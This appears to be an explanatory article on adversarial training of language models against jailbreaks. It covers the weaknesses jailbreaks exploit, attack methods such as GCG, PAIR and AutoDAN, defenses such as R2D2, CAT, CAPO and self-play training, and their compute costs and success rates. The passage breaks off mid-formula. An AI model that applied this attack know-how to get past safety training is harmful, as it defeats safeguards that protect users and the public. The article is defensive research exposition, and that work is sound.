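# Adversarial training against jailbreaks: what it costs and whether cost decides its use

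## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and the kinds of cost

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a search procedure looks for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of language models use it mainly to defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The method takes a lot of computation because the search is repeated throughout training, and each search runs the model many times.

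### Safety training and its gaps

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Developers next fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches refusal. Typically, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable.

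*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. The paper attributes the success of such attacks to two weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing conflicts with the first two objectives. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can follow some forms of request that look nothing like the examples it was trained to refuse.

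To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built attacks from each weakness and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest models of spring 2023 from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 that came from the two companies' own safety testing. For some attacks, the researchers also changed the ingredient thought to make them work, and those attacks lost their effect. These results are decent evidence that both weaknesses exist but weaker evidence that there are no others, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the account as a hypothesis. If the account is right, making models larger does not solve the problem by itself, because more pretraining widens the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers, unless safety training broadens too.

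The usual measure of how exposed a model is to an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test set for jailbreaks, write it for a single harmful behavior $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $c$ is a judge (usually another language model) that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over many behaviors gives the headline figure. An answer counts even if it is wrong, provided the model was clearly trying, so the rate measures willingness and not how dangerous the answer would be in practice. It is also touchy about set-up. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of answer the model generates, which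 earlier papers had not standardized, could shift the rate by up to 30%. Rates from different papers therefore often do not compare.

Attackers can try one attack after another, so *MIXAT* (2025) introduces a stricter measure, the at-least-one attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in the test set succeeds. This rate can be much higher than the success rate of any single attack. On one adversarially trained model with 7 billion parameters, no single attack of the seven tested (one of them just the plain request) succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one succeeded on 70%.

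### The min-max objective

Ordinary safety training uses examples that somebody thought to include. Adversarial training replaces these with examples computed against the model as it stands. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who were working on image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

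Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$; $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; $\delta$ is a change to the input, from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes the attacker may make; and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model does badly. The goal is to find the parameters that give the lowest average loss when every input has undergone the worst change allowed. The "max" is the inner loop, which searches for the most damaging version of each input. The "min" is the outer loop, which trains the model on those inputs.

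Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the inner loop approximates it. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the permitted range. Each step runs the model on the altered input and computes the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each input number to increase the loss. It then moves every number a small fixed amount in that direction and clips any that leave the permitted range back to its limit. After $K$ steps, the training procedure updates the model's parameters once.

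The formula is appealing because it offers a guarantee that if the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ works. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the search for the change with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching much the same loss, which suggests, but does not prove, that a gradient-based search would not find a much higher one.

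$\mathcal{S}$ is harder to define for language than for images. An attacker who alters an image has to keep it looking like the same image, so a small limit on the change to each pixel is a reasonable model of the attack. But a jailbreak can be any text, as Mazeika and colleagues point out. A developer must therefore train against a stand-in, such as a short string of tokens added to the prompt or small shifts in the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Only experiments can show how far the resulting robustness carries over to the attacks people actually write.

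### Toward, away and utility

The loss changes as well. An image classifier has one right label, and any wrong one will do for the attacker. Someone attacking a chatbot wants a particular harmful answer, so the inner loop looks for the altered prompt $\hat{x}$ that makes this answer most probable. The outer loop then trains on a loss with three parts, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced. In the form that Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give it, this is

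$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}$$

averaged over the training data. The toward loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer the attacked prompt with a refusal. The away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The utility loss uses separate data, ordinary questions $x$ with good answers $y$, and falls as the model gets better at answering them.

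The utility loss is needed to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. Suppose a model has a 99% probability of responding to any prompt with "Sorry, I can't do that". Its toward loss is about 0.01, which is nearly perfect, and its away loss is also excellent because the harmful answer has a probability below 1%. Neither term penalizes this model, because refusal is the right answer to every prompt in the harmful data. On an ordinary question, however, the proper answer has a probability of at most 1%, so the utility loss is at least 4.6, and training moves the model away from blanket refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues note that the earlier work needed the term for this reason. They also offer a version without it, which instead penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior. Even with the utility loss, the model may refuse harmless questions unlike any in the utility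 data.

The away loss has no lower bound because it uses the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability. Training can therefore keep lowering it long after that probability has become negligible. The loss is −4.6 at a probability of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%. Xhonneux and colleagues prevent this with a cut-off. Mazeika and colleagues had instead used $-\log(1-p)$, which levels off at zero without one, but when Xhonneux and colleagues tried that form, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Such details affect how much capability a model loses, separately from how much computing the training takes.

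### Counting passes

A forward pass is one run of the model on some text. A backward pass works back through the same computation to get the gradients. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token for a forward pass and about $4N$ for a backward pass. The 2 is there because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains. An ordinary training step therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token. The rule leaves out a part of the computation that grows with the length of the text, which is small except for very long contexts. *Performance Foundations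 of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still assumes the same two-to-one ratio.

Now add an inner loop. Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the parameter update takes one more of each, so $K$ steps make training roughly $K+1$ times as expensive, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put it. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a training example of 200 tokens, the figures are:

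| Attack steps ($K$) | Forward + backward passes | Operations per example | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 | 8.4 trillion | 1 |
| 1 | 2 + 2 | 16.8 trillion | 2 |
| 7 | 8 + 8 | 67.2 trillion | 8 |
| 10 | 11 + 11 | 92.4 trillion | 11 |

The rule slightly overestimates training time. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training of an image classifier and 5,418 minutes for training with seven attack steps, a ratio of 6.9 where the rule gives 8. Part of the difference may arise because an attack step needs gradients only for the input, so a program can skip the half of the backward pass that computes gradients for the parameters. The multiplier applies only to the stage in which the developer runs attacks, which for a language model is normally a short fine-tuning stage and not pretraining.

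Papers often count forward and backward passes equally, which can distort a comparison because a backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per attack for R2D2, an early method that trains against text attacks, and 10 of each for their own method. R2D2 therefore uses about 128 times as many passes but, on prompts of equal length, only about 86 times as many operations.

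### How image researchers cut the cost

The inner loop required too much computation from the start. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that imperceptible changes to an image could alter a network's prediction, but their optimization procedure for finding those changes was too slow to make training on them practical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient step, and training on the results cut a digit classifier's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Models trained this way resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones, so Mądry and colleagues trained against multi-step attacks, which took about four days on one graphics processor for a small image dataset. Shafahi and colleagues then found that one backward pass can supply the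 gradients for both the parameters and the attack. Their "free" method updates both together, repeats each batch of images several times in a row so that the attack can build up, and goes through the dataset correspondingly fewer times. It took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training, and achieved about the same robustness as multi-step training.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that single-step training works after all if the search for an attack starts from a random point. They trained a robust classifier in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the free method and 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues. This comparison overstates the benefit of using a single step, because most of the saving came from general tricks for fast training that have nothing to do with attacks. With the same tricks, seven-step training took 69 minutes and single-step training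 took 12, and the seven-step model was somewhat more robust (51% accuracy under attack against 46%). Single-step training can also fail in a way that tests on ordinary images don't reveal. When the step was too large, accuracy under a strong attack fell to zero while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 86%. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and researchers on fast methods are still trying to overcome it, as in *SORA* (2026).

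### Five kinds of cost

Training compute is the easiest cost of adversarial training to count, but a developer also faces lost capability, over-refusal, run-time compute, and staff time or delay. Writers on AI safety collectively call such extra costs an alignment tax. These costs are measured in different units and fall on different people, so adding them up requires judging what each is worth.

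Training compute includes more than the final run. Xhonneux and colleagues report 3.2 seconds per update and 780 updates for one of their methods, or about 42 minutes on a single processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their experiments together took at least 1,904 processor-hours.

Lost capability means doing worse at ordinary tasks, and benchmark scores are the usual measure of it. Image models also lost capability. In the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.0% to 87.3% with seven-step training, and to 86.0% with the free method, which used much less computing. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones, and users experience it directly. It needs its own tests because a model that refuses half of users' requests can still score well on some common benchmarks, which only compare the probabilities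 the model gives to a fixed set of answers.

Run-time compute is the extra computation a safeguard needs each time someone uses the model. Adversarial training adds almost none, since the finished model is the same size as before. A run-time filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts and answers, leaves the model unchanged but needs compute for every request. Developers can use both. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, they combine refusal training with filters on inputs and outputs.

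Staff time and delay are the hardest costs to quantify, and papers seldom try. Every new method has settings that someone must tune, and Xhonneux and colleagues list the number of settings as a limitation of their method. Slow training also means fewer experiments. Wong and colleagues argue that the expense of adversarial training had held back research on robustness, because researchers could not scale it to much larger networks or test new ideas quickly.

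## Training against attacks written in text

The fast methods for images work because a pixel is a number, which an attack can raise or lower slightly by following the gradient. A prompt is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an attack can't change a token such as "cake" slightly. Training a language model on attacks written in text therefore requires a different and much slower kind of search.

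### Why searching over words is slow

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a backward pass can compute gradients for those numbers just as it can for pixels. But a gradient predicts only the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large change. Gradients can at best suggest which replacements to try, and the search has to run the model on the altered prompt to find out whether a replacement helps the attack. It can't try every combination, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{90}$ different strings.

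*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early study of defenses against jailbreaks, reports that even strong adversarial training on continuous data such as images uses fewer than 10 gradient steps per training step. Text attacks at the time needed thousands of model evaluations, and one attack could take hours on several processors. The researchers therefore approximated adversarial training by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts. Mazeika and colleagues point out that these prompts were not updated as the model changed, and they describe the results as negative.

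Mazeika and colleagues wanted attacks that did adapt. They chose greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automatic text search, because it was the most effective attack they had found on robust models. One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU), so 4,000 attacks would occupy one A100 for about eight weeks. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, one attack requires hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

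A developer can save most of this by searching for attacks less often. *MIXAT* describes methods that generate all their attacks before training starts, and Mazeika and colleagues mention one that generated new attacks four times during training. But such attacks target an older version of the model, and the current version may already have learned to resist them.

### The stored pool in R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the method Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, searches at every training step but never finishes a search. It borrows the idea from the "free" training of image classifiers, in which an attack builds up over repeated passes through the same images. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks, each paired with the opening of a harmful answer that the attack is trying to obtain. One training step goes as follows:

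1. The program draws 8 attacks at random from the pool.
2. It improves each one with 5 steps of GCG against the model as it now stands, and puts the improved versions back.
3. It computes the away loss on the harmful answers and the toward loss on a fixed refusal.
4. It computes the utility loss on UltraChat, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations.
5. It adds the three losses and updates the model's parameters once.

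Every 50 steps, the program also resets a random 20% of the pool, so that the attacks don't all settle into the same form.

The pool works because one update changes the model only a little. An attack that nearly succeeded some training steps ago is still a good starting point, and five more search steps may be enough to make it succeed. Over the 500 training steps in the original run, each slot in the pool came up about 22 times, for a total of about 110 search steps, though resets discarded the results of some of them.

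GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that was among the most robust then available. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the comparison, but by less for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model rewrites the request. In later tests in *MIXAT*, GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model, but persuasive rewordings succeeded on 65% of requests and jailbreaks written by people on 45%. For 77.5% of requests, at least one of the attacks tested succeeded. The model also refused many harmless requests.

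Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of attack at once. If each kind needed its own search through text, training would take more compute with every kind added.

### What R2D2 costs

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the passes R2D2 needs. It refreshes a stored attack with five GCG steps. Each step tests 512 candidates and needs one further forward pass, so one refresh takes $5\times 513=2{,}565$ forward passes, plus 5 backward passes for the gradients. These 2,570 passes are perhaps a hundredth of what a full attack takes.

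For the whole run, they took the settings from the code that Mazeika and colleagues released, which specify 2,000 updates on batches of 256 examples. Only 32 examples in each batch are attacks, and the other 224 are ordinary conversations. Each attack counts twice more for the toward and away losses. The total is

$$\underbrace{(224+2\cdot 32+32\cdot 2565)\cdot 2000}_{\text{164,736,000 forward}}\;+\;\underbrace{(224+2\cdot 32+32\cdot 5)\cdot 2000}_{\text{896,000 backward}}\;=\;165{,}632{,}000.$$

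More than 99% of these passes belong to the search.

Dividing the total by the 64,000 attacked examples gives about 2,588 passes each, compared with hundreds of thousands for an attack built from scratch. The stored pool saves the difference. Dividing by all 512,000 examples in the batches gives about 323 passes each, which makes the pool look eight times more effective than it is, because only one example in eight is an attack.

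The original run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). It refreshed 4,000 attacks, which would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours to generate from scratch at 20 minutes each. Refreshing them therefore reduced GPU time by a factor of about 10, while the count of passes suggests a saving closer to 100. Both are rough estimates from different settings, and either could be off by several times.

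Other researchers have since run R2D2 or estimated its cost, and their figures differ mainly because their settings do:

| Source | Set-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 updates on eight A100s | 128 GPU-hours |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 2,000 updates, timed on one A100 at 1,568 seconds each | 165.6 million passes; about 870 GPU-hours if run in full |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat on eight GPUs, under 12 hours | under 96 GPU-hours; 6,558 times the passes of refusal training without attacks |
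| *MIXAT* | a model with 7 billion parameters | over 100 GPU-hours |

The multiplier of 6,558 comes from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, and it exaggerates the difference in money and time. Their own method, which attacks the numbers inside the model, used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. This is probably partly because R2D2's passes are nearly all forward passes on short prompts, and a processor can run many of those at once. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the count of passes doesn't reflect this. GPU-hours are the better guide for a developer deciding what to spend. By that measure, R2D2 takes several days at most on one large machine for a small model. It is a burden mainly when someone wants to repeat it many times to tune the settings,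 or to apply it to a model a hundred times larger.

Researchers still study R2D2. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026) uses it to examine how adversarial training changes the parts of a model that control refusal.

### Paying people to find failures

Before automatic attacks on chatbots worked well, researchers hired people to write attacks. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this approach at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their system continued short stories and was supposed never to add a sentence in which a character gets hurt. A classifier with 304 million parameters, very small for a language model, screened the sentences. Contractors tried to write passages about injuries that the classifier would label harmless, and the researchers then retrained it on the examples the contractors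 found.

The researchers collected training examples in three rounds. In the first, contractors produced 1,492 examples unaided. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the 12,514 paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the third, contractors produced 4,904 more using a tool the researchers had built, which highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

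A timing experiment gives a rough measure of the labor in the last round. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier unaided and 13 minutes with the tool. These averages rose to 44 and 26 minutes for the fully trained classifier. At 13 to 26 minutes each, the 4,904 examples represent roughly 1,100 to 2,100 hours of work, not counting the time spent checking labels. Computing was a minor expense by comparison. The times per attack are not far from the 20 minutes that GCG needs, but an hour of a contractor's time usually costs more than an hour on a graphics processor, and a company can't hire trained contractors as quickly as it can rent processors.

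The doubling of search time is the main evidence that the training worked. It is also the main problem with paying contractors to find failures, because each new failure takes longer to find, and so costs more, as the classifier improves. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors facing the more robust classifiers tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers, using the same tool, could still find blatant ones. Longer search times may therefore reflect the contractors' limits as well as the classifier's strength.

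The labor did not make the classifier completely reliable, but it did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary text. On about 100,000 ordinary story snippets, each of the four versions missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues used people because no program could reliably decide whether a sentence described an injury, and because their attempt to train a language model as the attacker failed.

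### Attackers that learn

Later researchers had better language models for writing attacks and judging the results. Their methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. An attacker model writes a prompt, the defender answers, a judge scores the answer for harm, and the attacker learns from the score. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to work by Perez and colleagues in 2022.

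A trained attacker spreads the computation used for search over many examples. GCG starts from scratch on each request and keeps only the finished string, whereas a trained attacker retains what worked on earlier requests in its parameters, so it can write a new attack in one go. For a 200-token prompt, one R2D2 refresh processes about 513,000 tokens. If a trained attacker and a defender each write 1,000 tokens, including their reasoning, the exchange comes to about 2,000 tokens, plus what the judge reads. The saving per attack is large, even though this comparison leaves out the attacker's training and its many failed attempts, and generating text one token at a time uses a processor less efficiently than running many short prompts together.

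*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the resources needed further by using one model as both attacker and defender. The method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model a request that is harmful or only looks harmful. The model first acts as attacker, rewriting the request to disguise which kind it is, and then as defender, answering the rewritten version without access to the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then determines the winner. The attacker scores if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

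Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender could always refuse, which is assumed to score zero, so its equilibrium score must be at least zero. If any prompt led to a harmful answer, which scores below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium the attacker has no reason to switch, so no such prompt exists. The proof is sound, but Liu and colleagues accept that training may never reach an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the scoring model rates the answer as safe.

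In experiments on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success rates by up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. Liu and colleagues describe it as a drop-in alternative to standard safety training that needs no significant extra compute. They are comparing it with other ways of fine-tuning a model, and they note that this kind of reinforcement learning can be resource-intensive. The claim is plausible for a developer who already uses reinforcement learning for safety, since the attacker's turn adds one more piece of generated text to each example. Compute would increase more for a developer who only fine-tunes on fixed examples.

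Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, use two separate models and train them in alternation, holding one fixed while the other learns. The attacker gets a head start. It trains alone, first on single prompts and then on conversations in which it can react to the defender's replies, because otherwise the defender would dominate from the beginning. For each harmful request, the attacker makes a group of $G$ attempts, and the training algorithm scores attempt $g$ relative to the rest:

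$$\hat{A}^{(g)}=\frac{r^{(g)}-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $r^{(g)}$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. A conversation of up to $K$ turns yields up to $G\times K$ training examples per request.

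Much of the expense here comes from using a third model, OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1, to judge the answers and the quality of the attacker's prompts, and to serve as the target while the attacker trains alone. The researchers save memory by training small add-on sets of parameters instead of the full models. They report that the defenders are competitive with earlier methods on safety and keep their general abilities.

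The formula also shows that computation is wasted when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, because each reward then equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. This will happen more often as the defender improves and whole groups of attacks fail, although Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the problem by giving partial credit. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors had much the same difficulty when their search times doubled.

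A learned attacker can also save compute but produce less varied attacks, because it can keep succeeding by repeating a trick that works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its attacks converged on a few patterns whatever the original request. Training the defender as well made the attacks 17.8% more diverse, as measured by similarity in meaning. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both, the variety of attacks still collapsed, and two recently proposed remedies did not fix it. They warn that a defender trained this way may remain weak against unfamiliar attacks.

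## Training against attacks on the model's internal numbers

Searching for attacks made of real tokens is slow because each attack takes thousands of passes through the model. During training, a developer can instead follow the gradient to change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, as image researchers do with pixels. Each of these attacks takes about twenty passes. Users can't type them, but a model trained to refuse under them also resists many attacks that users can type.

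### Embeddings, hidden layers and the ball

A language model first looks up each token of the prompt in a table. The entry for a token is its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The table in Llama 2 7B has 32,000 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. The model then passes the prompt's embeddings through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2 7B. Each layer revises every token's list using the lists for the tokens before it, and the final lists determine the probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the layers between the embeddings and the output hidden or latent layers. An attack can change the embeddings before the first layer or the lists at a hidden layer, where they already combine information from across the prompt.

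During training, the developer keeps the altered numbers within a small distance of the originals, because an attacker who can set these numbers freely can get any answer. The developer uses gradient steps to find a damaging point within that distance and trains the model to refuse there. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the attack broke every model they tried it on, including the adversarially trained ones. They took this as a sign that training had not simply hidden the gradients that the attack follows.

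### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues published two such methods, CAT (continuous adversarial training) and CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization). Both attack the embeddings, and both find the attack in the same way. If the prompt $x$ has $n$ tokens, the attack adds a change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of token $i$, chosen from the set

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\big\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n):\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i\big\}.$$

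Here $\|\delta_i\|_2$ is the length of the change and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the ball. Every token has its own ball, so the attack can alter the whole prompt at once, but it can't add tokens. The radius is a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings. According to the main text, it was 5% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 7.5% for Zephyr 7B, and 10% for the smaller Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. The appendix lists different values for some of the smaller models, up to 30%.

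Each attack step applies the update

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big).$$

This is the projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues used on images, with steps of size $\alpha$, except that it now raises the probability of a particular harmful answer, $y_{\text{harm}}$. Each attack takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, and then the training program updates the model once. To save memory, the researchers stored the original parameters in compressed form and trained only small sets of added parameters.

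CAT then uses the three-part loss described earlier, with a weight of 0.5 on the toward and away losses and 1 on the utility loss. The safe answer is always the same short refusal. Seven of every eight training examples are ordinary conversations. The cut-off that keeps the away loss from falling forever works like this, for a loss $L'$ and a cut-off value $c$:

$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'\ge c,\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'<c.\end{cases}$$

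Below the cut-off, further improvement counts for a thousandth of what it did before. (The published formula has the inequality the other way round, but the appendix describes this version.) For most models the cut-off was −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. Training therefore does little more to lower the probability of a harmful answer once it is under about 0.7%, or to raise the probability of a refusal once it is over about 61%.

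CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts identity preference optimization, a method of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and compares the model being trained, $\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\theta_0$:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

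(The published version has an error here too, an extra minus sign that would reverse the training.) The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model prefers the refusal while under attack than the original model did on the plain prompt. The setting $\beta$ determines the target for $h$. With $\beta=0.25$, the target is $h=2$, or a preference about 7.4 times as strong. If the original model was ten times as likely to refuse a request as to give the harmful answer, training aims for 74 times. The loss penalizes overshooting as much as falling short (it is 4 at both $h=0$ and $h=4$), so CAPO does not need a cut-off.

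Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this loss implicitly keeps the model close to its original behavior, which prevents it from refusing everything. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the loss compares the trained model with the original only on harmful prompts. It protects answers to ordinary questions indirectly, by giving training a stopping point.

The frozen copy receives the plain prompt. When the researchers attacked its input as well, training became unstable. They used the same attack for both the toward and away losses, although the change that most encourages a harmful answer may not be the one that most discourages a refusal. They did not try computing a separate attack for each loss, which might work better but would nearly double the computation in the inner loop.

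### Attack success before and after

The tests used GCG and two attacks that produce more natural text. AutoDAN evolves prompts by a genetic algorithm, combining and mutating the ones that work best, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in light of the target's replies. The rates are percentages of 40 harmful requests:

| Model | Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
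| Gemma 2B | original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
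| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For Zephyr 7B, the paper gives inconsistent figures. CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 75% to either 0% or 5%, and PAIR's from 87.5% to either 0% or 10%.

GCG and AutoDAN became much less successful on every model. CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini and reduced it only slightly on Mistral, whereas CAPO brought it below 10% on both. With 40 requests, one more successful attack raises the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

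Later researchers have repeated the experiment on other models. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models with CAT and tested each with six attacks on 100 harmful requests, trying every attack prompt five times. Success rates fell in 35 of the 36 pairings of model and attack. GCG's success rate fell from 11–85%, depending on the model, to 3–24%. The rate for PAIR, which CAT had struggled to stop in the original tests, fell from 21–64% to 4–15%. CAPO did worse than CAT in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), with average attack success rates of 22.6% on Zephyr and 44.1% on Mistral, compared with 7.5% and 10.0% after CAT.

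To test whether the robustness comes from the attacks or whether any extra training on refusals would have done as well, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same preference training without the attacks. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. With the attacks, it had fallen by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-mini. This is the paper's best evidence that the attacks matter, since everything else stayed the same.

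The researchers also tried reducing the ten attack steps to one, with a step as large as the radius of the ball. On Gemma, the one-step version of CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, more than the ten-step version did, but benchmark scores fell slightly more. It needs a quarter of the passes rather than a tenth, because the passes for the toward and away losses remain. The result is promising, but it covers only one small model and one attack. Single-step training can also cause the catastrophic overfitting seen in image classifiers. Testing the one-step model with a longer continuous attack would show whether this happened here, but the researchers reported results only for GCG.

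### Attacking the hidden layers

Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack deeper into the model. Their reasoning was that hidden layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so an attack there might activate the harmful behavior more directly, and training against it might remove the behavior more thoroughly. They split the model into a lower part $f$, which turns the prompt into the lists of numbers at some hidden layer, and an upper part $g$, which turns those lists into an answer. The attack solves

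$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;-\log P\big(y_{\text{harm}}\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-P\big(y_{\text{safe}}\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big),$$

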